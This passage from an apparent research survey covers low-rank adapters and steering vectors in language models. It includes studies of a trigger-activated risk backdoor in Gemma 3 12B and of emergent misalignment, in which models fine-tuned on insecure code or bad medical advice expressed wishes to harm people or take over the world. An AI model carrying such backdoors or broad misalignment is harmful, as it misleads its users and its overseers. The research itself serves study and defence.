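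Chen and colleagues state that they do not assume a pretrained dense matrix. They also show that adding a multiple of the identity to each low-rank matrix, giving αI + UVᵀ, is enough to remove orthogonal blindness. The identity term passes every input direction through, and deep networks of such matrices can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. In a transformer, the residual stream provides a similar path around every layer.

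### Where the change sits

The rank condition applies to the output of the changed matrix. Whether it also applies to what enters the residual stream depends on the operations performed on that output first.

In an attention layer, each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and the layer adds up the value vectors, weighted by the scores. The output matrix W_O then maps the sum into the residual stream. Ordinary attention first converts the scores with the softmax function into positive weights that sum to one, while linear attention skips this step. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, works with linear attention and proves that the effect of a rank-one update depends on which matrix gets it. A short calculation shows why:

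- Output matrix: if z is the weighted sum of the value vectors, the update adds b(a·z), which is always a multiple of b.
- Value matrix: the value vector at position j changes by b(a·xⱼ). Every term in the weighted sum changes along b, so the layer's output changes by a multiple of W_O b.
- Query matrix: the query at position i changes by b(a·xᵢ), so each score changes by a·xᵢ times the dot product of b with that position's key. The layer adds a new mixture of value vectors that come from the text itself.
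- Key matrix: the score for position j changes by a·xⱼ times the dot product of b with the query, which again alters the mixture.

The direction of the change is fixed before the model reads any text in the first two cases, but depends on the context in the last two. Suppose a query update raises the attention score of a token whose value vector, after multiplication by the output matrix, is (1, 0) in one text and (0, 3) in another. The same update pushes the residual stream along the first axis in one text and along the second axis in the other.

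The calculation for the value and output matrices doesn't depend on how the layer computes its attention scores, so it also holds with softmax. But most transformers split each attention layer into several heads, each with its own scores and its own section of the value vectors. A rank-one update to the full value matrix has a write vector with a section for each head, and the heads scale their sections by different amounts, so with 32 heads the changes to the residual stream can span up to 32 directions. A rank-one update to the output matrix can still change the residual stream along only one direction, because that matrix acts after the heads' results are joined.

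The paper's experiments agree with its theorem. Updates to the value and output matrices produced exactly rank-one shifts in the activations, while updates to the query and key matrices produced shifts that were less concentrated in one direction and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, but the combined effect was not the sum of their effects and those of the value and output changes.

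The effect of a constant shift also depends on where it is added. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, proves that adding one vector to all the keys a position attends to has no effect, because every score rises by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Adding one vector to all the values adds that vector to the output, because the attention weights sum to one. In many language models, the result for keys holds only roughly, if at all, because they rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a bias added before the rotation is no longer the same for every key. A constant shift to the query raises the scores of keys that point in a particular direction, and so changes where every position attends.

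Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so a rank-one change to each can change this product by a matrix of rank two. A task may not require matching the scores exactly, though. Softmax gives (T, 0) and (2T, 0) almost the same weights when T is large, although the scores differ by T. For every k ≥ 3, Conangla Planes constructs an attention pattern whose exact finite scores need an update of rank k. An update of rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ can come as close as desired to the limit that the pattern approaches as the scores grow. For k = 3, that means rank two instead of three. These patterns are artificial, and nobody knows how often language tasks allow a lower rank in this way.

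Conangla Planes also bounds the attention error of the best update of each rank, meaning how far its attention weights are from the target's. If the best rank-r query update leaves an average squared score error of T, the attention error is at most the smaller of T/4 and √(2T). The lower bound needs more assumptions and can be very loose. In one illustration, the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000. Both bounds cover only the attention weights, and later layers may amplify or cancel the remaining error.

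MLP layers have a similar division. A rank-one update b aᵀ to the down-projection adds only multiples of b to the residual stream, but an update to the up-projection passes through the layer's nonlinear part first. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the MLP uses its input h to compute the up-projection's output and a second vector, m, which has been through a nonlinear function. It multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and applies the down-projection to the product. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* shows how changes to each matrix affect the result. An up-projection update b aᵀ changes the vector that reaches the down-projection by (a·h) times the coordinate-by-coordinate product of m and b.

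This is enough to produce the pair of corrections that a single direction could not. With b = (2, 2) and a = (1, 1), the gate is 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If m equals the input in both cases, the update adds (2, 0) to the first and (0, 2) to the second. The original network already distinguishes the inputs through m, and the rank-one update uses that difference.

The read vector is also limited to the input that reaches it. In another example from *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Rescaling F changes the output at x = 1 but not at x = −1, because F(−1) is 0. A change applied after the sum can alter both outputs, but it can't adjust x and F(x) separately.

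### Depth in place of rank

Two rank-one updates in successive layers can also make the corrections (2, 0) and (0, 2). If both layers start as the identity matrix, an update with b = (2, 0) and a = (1, 0) triples the first coordinate in the first layer, and an update with b = (0, 2) and a = (0, 1) triples the second coordinate in the second layer. Together they turn (1, 0) into (3, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 3).

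*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Zeng and Lee, proves the general version for linear networks, which multiply matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. Suppose L layers each get an update of rank at most R. The change in the product of the matrices can be written as a sum of L terms, each of rank at most R, so its rank is at most RL. Zeng and Lee show that if certain matrices are invertible, well-chosen updates achieve the best possible change of that rank. The smallest error is then the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E, where E is the difference between the target matrix and the original product. With rank-one updates in L layers, the network can match the target exactly if E has rank L or less.

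In a linear network, adding constant shifts at any number of layers has the same effect as adding one shift at the end. For example, two layers with shifts v₁ and v₂ compute W₂(W₁x + v₁) + v₂, which equals W₂W₁x plus the single vector W₂v₁ + v₂. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added at the last layer closed much less of the gap to full fine-tuning than a vector added at the best single layer. This difference is evidence that nonlinearity matters, because in a linear network a shift at the end could reproduce a shift at any earlier layer.

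For nonlinear networks, Zeng and Lee consider ReLU layers, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They ask when low-rank updates can turn a frozen network of width D into a given, shallower target network of the same width. The proof assigns several frozen layers to each target layer and has two steps:

1. Raise the biases in all but the last layer of each group until every number there stays positive. ReLU then changes nothing, and these layers behave like plain matrices. This works because the theorem assumes bounded inputs.
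2. Use the linear result to choose low-rank updates that make the product of the group's matrices equal the target layer's matrix, and adjust the last bias to match.

If a frozen network of width D has M times as many layers as the target, weight changes of rank D/M are enough to match the target exactly. This holds with probability 1 when the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions. In experiments with width 16, a frozen network of four layers and a target of two, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts. At lower ranks, ordinary training reached a lower error than the theorem's construction.

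The proof depends on retraining the biases to turn off the nonlinearity, which it can't otherwise handle. Standard LoRA leaves the biases alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Zeng and Lee also prove that if the first layer is random and frozen, retraining the later layers can't match even a one-layer target, however many parameters are retrained. A ReLU layer can send different inputs to the same output, and no later layer can separate them again.

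Rank-one updates need the most layers in this trade-off between rank and depth. To match an arbitrary target, a network of width 12,288 would need 12,288 frozen layers for every target layer, far more than language models have. The updates would together contain about twice as many parameters as the target. Chen and colleagues find a similar result for products of matrices of the form αI + UVᵀ. The number of factors needed to build a matrix W depends on how far W is from a multiple of the identity, measured by the smallest rank of W − γI over all non-zero γ. Building a typical dense matrix this way takes roughly twice as many parameters as storing it. The method saves parameters only when W is close to a multiple of the identity in this sense.

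The required rank is lower if the target is close to the original model, because only the rank of the difference matters. But fine-tuning usually keeps the model's depth the same, so M = 1. The theorem for ReLU networks then requires each layer's update to have the full rank of the difference at that layer, and depth does not reduce this requirement. Zeng and Lee's transformer theorem also compares models of equal depth, and it omits the skip connections that form the residual stream. Its required rank falls to half the width because attention multiplies matrices in pairs, queries with keys and values with outputs, and the ranks of the two updates in a pair add up. Zeng and Lee leave the error at lower ranks to future work, so their theorem does not estimate the error for a transformer with rank-one updates.

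When many layers each get a rank-one update, each update can still add only multiples of its own write vector to its matrix's output, whatever input reaches that layer. In a linear network, L such updates can make corrections that span at most L directions, so twenty perpendicular corrections need at least twenty updated layers.

The total effect has no comparable limit in a nonlinear network. One update can change which units are active in later layers, or which tokens later attention layers draw from, and the resulting changes can extend beyond L directions. *MetaSteer* (2026) puts low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices in every layer. It makes the same distinction between the direct update at each matrix, which stays within a few dimensions, and the richer combined effect of attention and many layers.

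## Can a single direction act on some inputs and stay silent on others?

A constant shift can change a model's answers on some inputs and not others, even though it adds the same vector to every input at the layer where it enters. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn the same addition into a large change on one input and no change on another. In one experiment, a single vector made a model take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them when it was absent. A rank-one update also has a gate that scales the change according to the input, but the gate is linear, which limits the conditions it can apply.

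### How a constant shift becomes conditional

Suppose a model chooses between an old answer and a new one, and gives the new one when its margin (the new answer's score minus the old answer's score) is above zero. Before any change, the margin is −0.5 on inputs that contain a trigger and −3 on all others, so the model always gives the old answer. Raising every margin by 1 takes them to 0.5 and −2. The same shift on every input therefore changes the answer only on inputs that contain the trigger.

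The original model already leaned 2.5 further towards the new answer when the trigger was present. Its margin was −0.5 with the trigger and −3 without it. The shift raised both margins by the same amount, making the first positive and leaving the second negative. Any increase between 0.5 and 3 would have done this. If the original margins had been reversed, every shift large enough to flip the triggered inputs would have flipped the others too. Adding the same amount to every margin can't change the order of the inputs, so this method works only if every triggered input starts with a higher margin than every other input.

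This selectivity also depends on the model always choosing the higher-scoring answer. If the model samples instead, it gives the new answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. The shift then raises that probability from 38% to 62% on triggered inputs, but also from 5% to 12% on the others. A larger shift makes the new answer more likely both with and without the trigger, because the two margins stay 2.5 apart. A shift of 1.75 gives the best balance, with probabilities of 78% on triggered inputs and 22% on the others. To reach 95% and 5%, the original margins would have to be 5.9 apart.

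A shift in an earlier layer can do better because it can change the margin by different amounts on different inputs. For a small shift v, the change in the margin is approximately v·∇m(h), where h is the activation and ∇m(h), the gradient, is the direction in which the margin rises fastest from h. In a real network, unlike a linear one, the gradient varies with h, so the later layers can make the same constant shift affect some inputs much more than others.

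The same shift can change a later unit's output on some inputs and have exactly no effect on others. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, so the output is 0 in both cases. Adding 1 to the unit's input changes the output to max(0, t), which is 1 with the trigger and still 0 without it.

Attention can also make a direction's effect depend on the input when the trigger is elsewhere in the text. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) showed in *DISCO* that adding the same vector q to every query in an attention head multiplies the ratio of the attention weights at positions i and j by exp(q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d), where kᵢ and kⱼ are the keys at those positions and d is their dimension. The effect of q therefore depends on the keys in the prompt.

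For example, suppose q·k/√d is 4 for the key of a trigger token and 0 for every other key. In a prompt without the trigger, the attention weights don't change. In a prompt where the trigger token had 2% of the head's attention, the ratio of its weight to the rest grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which raises its share to 53%. If the trigger token's value vector raises the margin, it's possible for the new answer to appear only on prompts that contain the trigger. The shift only makes a later token attend more to the trigger, so the model must already have a key that sets the trigger apart and a value that favours the new answer.

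### The risk backdoor

Wang and colleagues tested whether a constant vector could produce conditional behaviour in practice. They trained Gemma 3 12B to have a backdoor: it should choose the riskier of two options when a trigger was present and the safer one otherwise. They used four triggers, all in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's message. They then asked the model whether it had a backdoor, to test whether it could report what it had learned.

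Wang and colleagues added the trained vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, so the vector's placement did not supply the condition, unlike in the function and city tasks. Both the vector and a LoRA adapter still reached about 100% accuracy on examples of the same kind not seen in training.

One proposed explanation involves attention. Some value vectors at the trigger's tokens may happen to point towards risk, and the added vector may change the last token's queries to match the keys at those tokens. Attention would then push the last token towards the risky option only when the prompt contains the trigger, because the changed queries would otherwise have nothing to match.

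To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's queries with those from the original model in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the final one. They varied the starting layer. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the trigger no longer worked.

This result narrows the possible mechanisms. In a language model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a vector added at the last token can't alter the keys or values at the trigger. With the original queries restored, the vector can influence the answer only through the last token's keys, values and MLP layers. Those routes were not enough, which counts against the idea that the vector merely raised every margin by the same amount. But the test does not show that the extra attention goes to the trigger, or that the values there point towards risk. Wang and colleagues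 call the evidence preliminary.

Other steering vectors depend little on changes to attention scores. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores while steering another behaviour, and the effect fell by only 8.83% across three model families.

Neither the vector nor the LoRA adapter taught the model to report its backdoor, and both did worse than the original model on questions about it. Since LoRA also failed, the constant shift can't explain the failure, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about what steering vectors can learn. The near-perfect accuracy on unseen choices also makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised its training examples. If the attention explanation is right, the vector may have failed simply because a question about backdoors contains no trigger for the changed queries to match.

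One working example refutes the general claim that a constant shift can't produce conditional behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the method would work. The model only had to choose between two options, so changing one margin was enough. A conditional change in the style or content of a long answer would have to persist over many tokens. The unseen examples were also of the same kind as the training examples, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how the model would treat a prompt that merely resembles the trigger.

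This experiment also differs from a weight change. A bias would add the vector at every token, which could alter the values that later tokens read and disturb the rest of the answer. A rank-one update could come closer to what Wang and colleagues did. Its read vector would only have to detect the position just before the answer, which chat models usually mark with the same few tokens in every prompt, and attention could still locate the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried this on the risk task.

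### Two triggers and a linear gate

A rank-one update can also build the condition into the gate. Suppose the input has two features, p and q, each 1 when its trigger is present and 0 when absent. If the layer's input represents each feature along its own direction, the gate is a weighted sum of p and q, plus a constant if all inputs share a common component. The gate can respond to p but not q, or the reverse. But it can't respond only when both are present, because its values for "neither" and "both" always add up to the same total as its values for "p only" and "q only".

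A later threshold can make up for this. In the table, the gate is p + q, the original margin is −1.5 on every input, and each unit of the gate raises the margin by 1.

| Triggers present | Gate | New margin | Answer | Needed for "both" | Needed for "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | Old | Old | Old |
| p only | 1 | −0.5 | Old | Old | New |
| q only | 1 | −0.5 | Old | Old | New |
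| Both | 2 | 0.5 | New | New | Old |

The model now gives the new answer only when both triggers are present. But an input with one trigger still gets half of the full addition, so if the model samples its answers, a single trigger raises the probability of the new answer from 18% to 38%.

Unlike a constant shift, a rank-one update can widen the distance between the margins. With a gate of 10p + 10q − 13.5, the margins become −15 with neither trigger, −5 with one and 5 with both. The probability of the new answer is then over 99% with both triggers and under 1% otherwise. However, the addition is much larger on every input, including those that should be left alone. Xu and colleagues found that stronger changes make a model's output less coherent.

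No choice of weights makes the model give the new answer only when exactly one of the triggers p and q is present. Let m be the original margin, the same on all four kinds of input. For the model to give the new answer with p only and with q only, m plus the gate value must be above zero in both cases, so 2m plus the sum of those two gate values must also be above zero. For it to keep the old answer with neither trigger and with both, 2m plus the sum of the other two gate values must be below zero. The two sums are equal, so these requirements contradict each other. The contradiction remains if the original margin is itself a weighted sum of p and q, or if the margin rises with the gate value but not in proportion to it.

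There are two ways out, and both rely on something that the network already computes:

- The layer's input may already contain the combination. If two earlier units compute max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p), their sum is 1 when exactly one trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A read vector that adds the two units gives exactly the gate that the task needs.
- Later layers may respond to the write vector in a way that first rises and then falls. With gates of 0, 1 and 2, for example, the expression max(0, g) − 2max(0, g − 1) gives 0, 1 and 0.

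The first workaround may be fairly common, since the model only needs units whose weighted sum approximates "exactly one", not a single unit dedicated to it. An MLP down-projection takes its input from thousands of nonlinear units, so a suitable sum may exist even for many combinations that people wouldn't call features of the model. But such a sum may not stay near zero on ordinary text.

The two triggers may also be at different positions. The gate can then combine them only if an earlier attention layer has brought information about both to the same position. If none has, the update can still add b at each trigger word, and later layers can combine the results. If an attention head in one of those layers gives equal weight to n tokens, one trigger word contributes b/n at a later position and two contribute 2b/n, the same 0, 1, 2 pattern as in the table.

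### What trained gates respond to

Training can produce very selective rank-one adapters. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) included near misses among the training examples, and their adapters responded to 95–98% of the intended prompts and to 0.1–4.5% of other prompts.

Without such counterexamples, gates are less selective. Ward and colleagues had a language model examine the 64 passages that activated each of their 448 gates most strongly. It judged 22% of the gates to be cleanly monosemantic, meaning they responded to one specific kind of content, which was about the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons in the original model. The gates responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and phrases people use when reasoning aloud.

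Combinations of gates were easier to interpret. Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the 448 gate values as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the roughly 2,000 features it found, 62% counted as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that each responded to one identifiable kind of input. One responded to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, and another to "is" when it introduced a mathematical definition. A condition that looks precise in the model's behaviour may therefore depend on several individually imprecise gates.

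A gate's strongest activations show what it responds to most, but not whether it is zero elsewhere. Ward and colleagues applied a threshold to a gate that responded to position numbers in molecule names, to make its strongest activations easier to see in context. A rank-one update has no such threshold, so it still acts weakly on unrelated words where the gate is small but not zero.

In this model's MLP layers, a nonlinear function can supply a threshold. When Ward and colleagues removed adapters one at a time, removing those on the MLP matrix that feeds directly into this function had the largest average effect. This fits the idea that linear gates work best when a nonlinear step follows, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

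Gates can also distinguish between subjects. In an Alignment Forum post, Ed and Anna studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained rank-one adapters on the MLP down-projections of nine layers, using examples of bad medical advice. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They described each adapter as an "if-then" rule, with the read vector as the condition and the write vector as the response, and asked whether any of the conditions were about medicine.

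They sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether they were about medicine. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from the nine gate values alone. The classifiers separated every pair of groups with more than 60% accuracy, and did best, at 69%, on harmful versus harmless medical answers. These accuracies are modest, since guessing between two groups of equal size would give 50%, but they show that the gates carry some information about both the subject and the harmfulness of an answer.

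The classifiers became easier to interpret when Ed and Anna kept only the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. Two adapters accounted for nearly all of the separation between harmful medical answers and other harmful answers. Six adapters helped separate harmful from harmless answers outside medicine. Ed and Anna concluded that the two adapters produce specifically medical misalignment and the six produce general misalignment. They also steered the model with different subsets of the adapters and report that the results support this division.

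A classifier's weights show which gates differ between two groups of answers, but they don't show whether an adapter is silent on either group. Even if the two medical adapters were perfectly selective, the model as a whole would not be, because the other six act on subjects ranging from relationship advice to politics. Training on medical examples put little pressure on the adapters to be silent on other subjects. Factual editing addresses this problem directly by calculating a read vector that keeps the gate as close to zero as possible on a sample of ordinary text.

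### When the effect varies by accident

Later layers also make the effect of a constant shift depend on the input when this is unintended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour had a set of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun made each vector by averaging the activation differences between the two answers over 250 questions.

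Braun then added each vector and measured how the margin changed on 500 other questions. The average effect was positive for many behaviours, but the effect varied between questions. On some, which Braun calls anti-steerable, the vector made the intended answer less likely. Earlier work on the same 36 behaviours had found that some behaviours could hardly be steered.

Averaging can produce this reversal on its own. Suppose the activation differences for three questions are (4, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 3). Their average, (2, 1), is the best single compromise and points broadly the same way as the first two. But its dot product with the third is −1, so adding it moves the third question's activation slightly away from the intended answer.

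Consistent with this, Braun found that behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences varied widely in direction, and some were perpendicular to the vector. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed clearly separate groups along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when the model's representation of a behaviour is too nonlinear for one direction to approximate.

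Changing how the vector was made did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever kind of prompt was used. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from how the model represents a behaviour than from the choice of prompt.

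The evidence is correlational. Scattered differences can explain a reversal, but so can a later layer that responds differently to the same vector in different contexts, and Braun's measurements don't separate these causes. The vectors were also all averages, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs for the risk task on the behaviour itself. Training could therefore favour a direction whose effect varied in the right way, which averaging does not do.

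A more specific explanation for the unwanted effects is that steering may disrupt attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering by adding constant vectors to the queries of attention heads. In ordinary prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and stronger steering shifted more of it. The model then became worse at reasoning and at finding information in the prompt.

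Removing the parts of the vector that affect attention repairs the damage but also removes the intended behaviour. Luo and colleagues removed the directions along which the keys vary most, and taking out directions that accounted for only 20% of this variation restored the model's other abilities but eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness. The intended behaviour depended on some of the same differences between keys that caused the damage.

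Luo and colleagues got better results by removing only the components that moved attention from heavily used tokens to little-used ones, and only in the heads where this happened most. The loss in other abilities fell by a factor of five to seven, while the vector kept more than 95% of its intended effect. The corrected vector is still the same for every input, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing a direction to which the rest of the network responds more selectively. Researchers can also train a vector for selectivity by penalising changes it makes to the model's answers on other inputs.

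## Why does training often find the broad behaviour instead of the narrow one?

Training often finds the broad behaviour because that behaviour fits the training examples better than the narrow one and requires a smaller change to the weights. A dataset of bad medical advice contains no questions about money, so nothing in training discourages a model from also giving bad financial advice. When researchers add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, either a rank-one adapter or a constant shift can learn to give bad advice only about medicine. A single direction can therefore express the narrow behaviour, even though ordinary training does not find it.

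The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave in many other contexts. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published did not expect it. The same team also produced the effect with other narrow datasets, including one of bad medical advice.

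Many studies measure broad misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

### Penalising changes outside medicine

Anna Soligo and Ed Turner tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Their research update with colleagues, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

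They first tried diluting the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Broad misalignment disappeared at a dilution of 1 to 12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They then added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(t), one form of the divergence is the sum of p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For example, if the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37.

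The training objective was the usual loss on bad medical advice plus a multiple of this divergence on other subjects. For the penalty text, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example on another subject, such as finance, keeping the structure as similar as possible. They used both good and bad answers. This made it hard for the model to keep the penalty low by responding to the form of a question or the tone of an answer rather than to the subject.

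This worked for a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each applied at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The resulting models could give bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions without giving any misaligned answers to the general ones.

The rank-one adapter could use its gate to separate medicine from other subjects. The steering vector has no gate, so later layers have to make its effect selective, as they did for the vector that made a model take risks only when a trigger was present.

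Some models seemed narrow only because they had learned the general direction too weakly to change their answers to general questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers to these questions but become broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up its learned parameters. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the parameters no longer caused broad misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues used these solutions for their comparisons.

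They also got a narrow model in a cruder way, by training repeatedly on very few examples. This worked with about 4 examples for a rank-one adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

### Why the broad solution costs less

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions by scaling each learned change to different sizes and measuring its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's with the same kind of adapter.

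Part of this result follows from the set-up. Ordinary training minimises the medical loss alone, while penalised training also has to keep other answers unchanged. A penalty can't lower the smallest medical loss an adapter can reach, so a narrow solution could at best have matched the broad one. The measurements show that the narrow solution's medical loss was higher, and that it stayed higher when the narrow change was allowed to be larger.

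The narrow solutions were also more sensitive to noise. Soligo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x. This keeps the size of the change constant if y is as long as x. With ε = 0.6, the new parameters contain 80% of the original change and 60% of the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. Good general solutions therefore seem to fill a larger region around the one that training found, which may make them easier to reach.

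The most direct test was to remove the penalty and keep training. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters all moved back to the general solution, and the models became emergently misaligned. So the narrow solution was unstable without the penalty. Training did eventually make a broadly misaligned model narrowly misaligned, but only with the penalty added.

It is less clear why the general solution should fit medical text better. If a model could tell perfectly when a question was medical, behaving normally elsewhere would not raise its loss on the medical examples. A co-author suggests in a comment under the post that the model separates subjects imperfectly and that the training loss penalises the misses heavily. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so one very low probability can outweigh many high ones.

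Suppose a general model gives every token of the bad advice a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow model gives 0.7 when it detects the subject, which is 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it doesn't. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but so is its average loss, at 0.57. Two fifths of that loss comes from the 5% of cases where it fails to detect the subject.

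A reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which would do little harm elsewhere. The explanation was a hypothesis, and the objection seems strong for questions as plainly medical as those in the dataset. The general solution could also be smaller for a reason that doesn't depend on the model missing medical questions. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, on both medical and general questions. The general direction may change the model's output more per unit of length because later layers already respond to it strongly.

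### Rank and insecure code

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) offer a different explanation, that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for the narrow behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with LoRA adapters of four ranks and sampled 800 answers from each model. The table gives the results as percentages.

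| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

Broad misalignment falls as the rank rises. Higher-rank models also answered in code more often, which could lower the rate in the first column without improving the model's behaviour. However, the rate among coherent prose answers falls too. Full fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0.3%, while the insecure-code rate in one run ended near 11%.

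The insecure-code rate rises less steadily. The rank-32 adapter wrote no more insecure code than the rank-one adapter, although it was only half as misaligned. If training simply replaced broad misalignment with the narrow skill as capacity grew, the insecure-code rate should have risen between these two ranks.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along a misalignment direction, which they calculated as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned answers. They compared this direction with the shift in average activations that each fine-tuning run caused. The cosine between the two was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model moved away from misalignment. Random directions gave about zero.

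One interpretation is that low-rank training has too few degrees of freedom to build a circuit specifically for insecure code. It would instead use the misalignment direction, which the model already has and which can partly produce such code. With more capacity, training could build the dedicated circuit and would no longer need the existing direction.

Two further measurements fit this account. In a full fine-tuning run, the insecure-code rate rose from 3.1% to as much as 13.9%, while broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, so the model evidently did not become broadly misaligned first and recover later. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how the loss on insecure code changed as they pushed activations along the misalignment direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52, so a push towards misalignment lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, it was about −0.004, so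 the direction no longer helped. But before training the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the initial benefit has little to do with insecurity.

Full fine-tuning behaves differently from very high-rank LoRA. LoRA's movement towards misalignment shrinks as the rank rises, but it never turned negative at any rank that Drake and Eberstadt tested. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from misalignment whether the training code was insecure or secure, with average cosines over four seeds of −0.073 and −0.065 respectively. This movement therefore looks like a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model, and it is poor evidence that training had built a special circuit for insecure code.

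"Rank one" also refers to a larger change here than in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. Drake and Eberstadt put an adapter on every linear layer, so even their smallest change has a separate write vector for each matrix, as in Ward and colleagues' set-up with 448 adapters.

### Too little capacity, or a cheaper solution?

Soligo and colleagues' narrow steering vector is evidence that low rank does not cause broad misalignment by making the narrow behaviour impossible to express. The vector acts at one layer and has far fewer adjustable numbers than Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one adapters. Insecure code may well need more of them, though. Bad medical advice could come from a single tendency to recommend the wrong thing, while insecure code needs a flaw that suits each program, such as a database query open to injection or a file that anyone can overwrite. A direct test would train rank-one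 adapters on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, with a penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects. If the adapters still failed to learn the narrow behaviour, the evidence for a lack of capacity would be much stronger.

For bad medical advice, extra capacity alone did not produce a narrow model. Soligo and colleagues' rank-32 adapter learned the general solution when they trained it without the penalty. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. They accept that capacity can't explain this case and suggest that the solution for medical advice already lies close to broad misalignment, closer than the solution for insecure code does. Their direct measure of this distance separates the two datasets only weakly, so they rely more on the loss slopes, which rank four datasets in the same order as the datasets' rates of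 broad misalignment.

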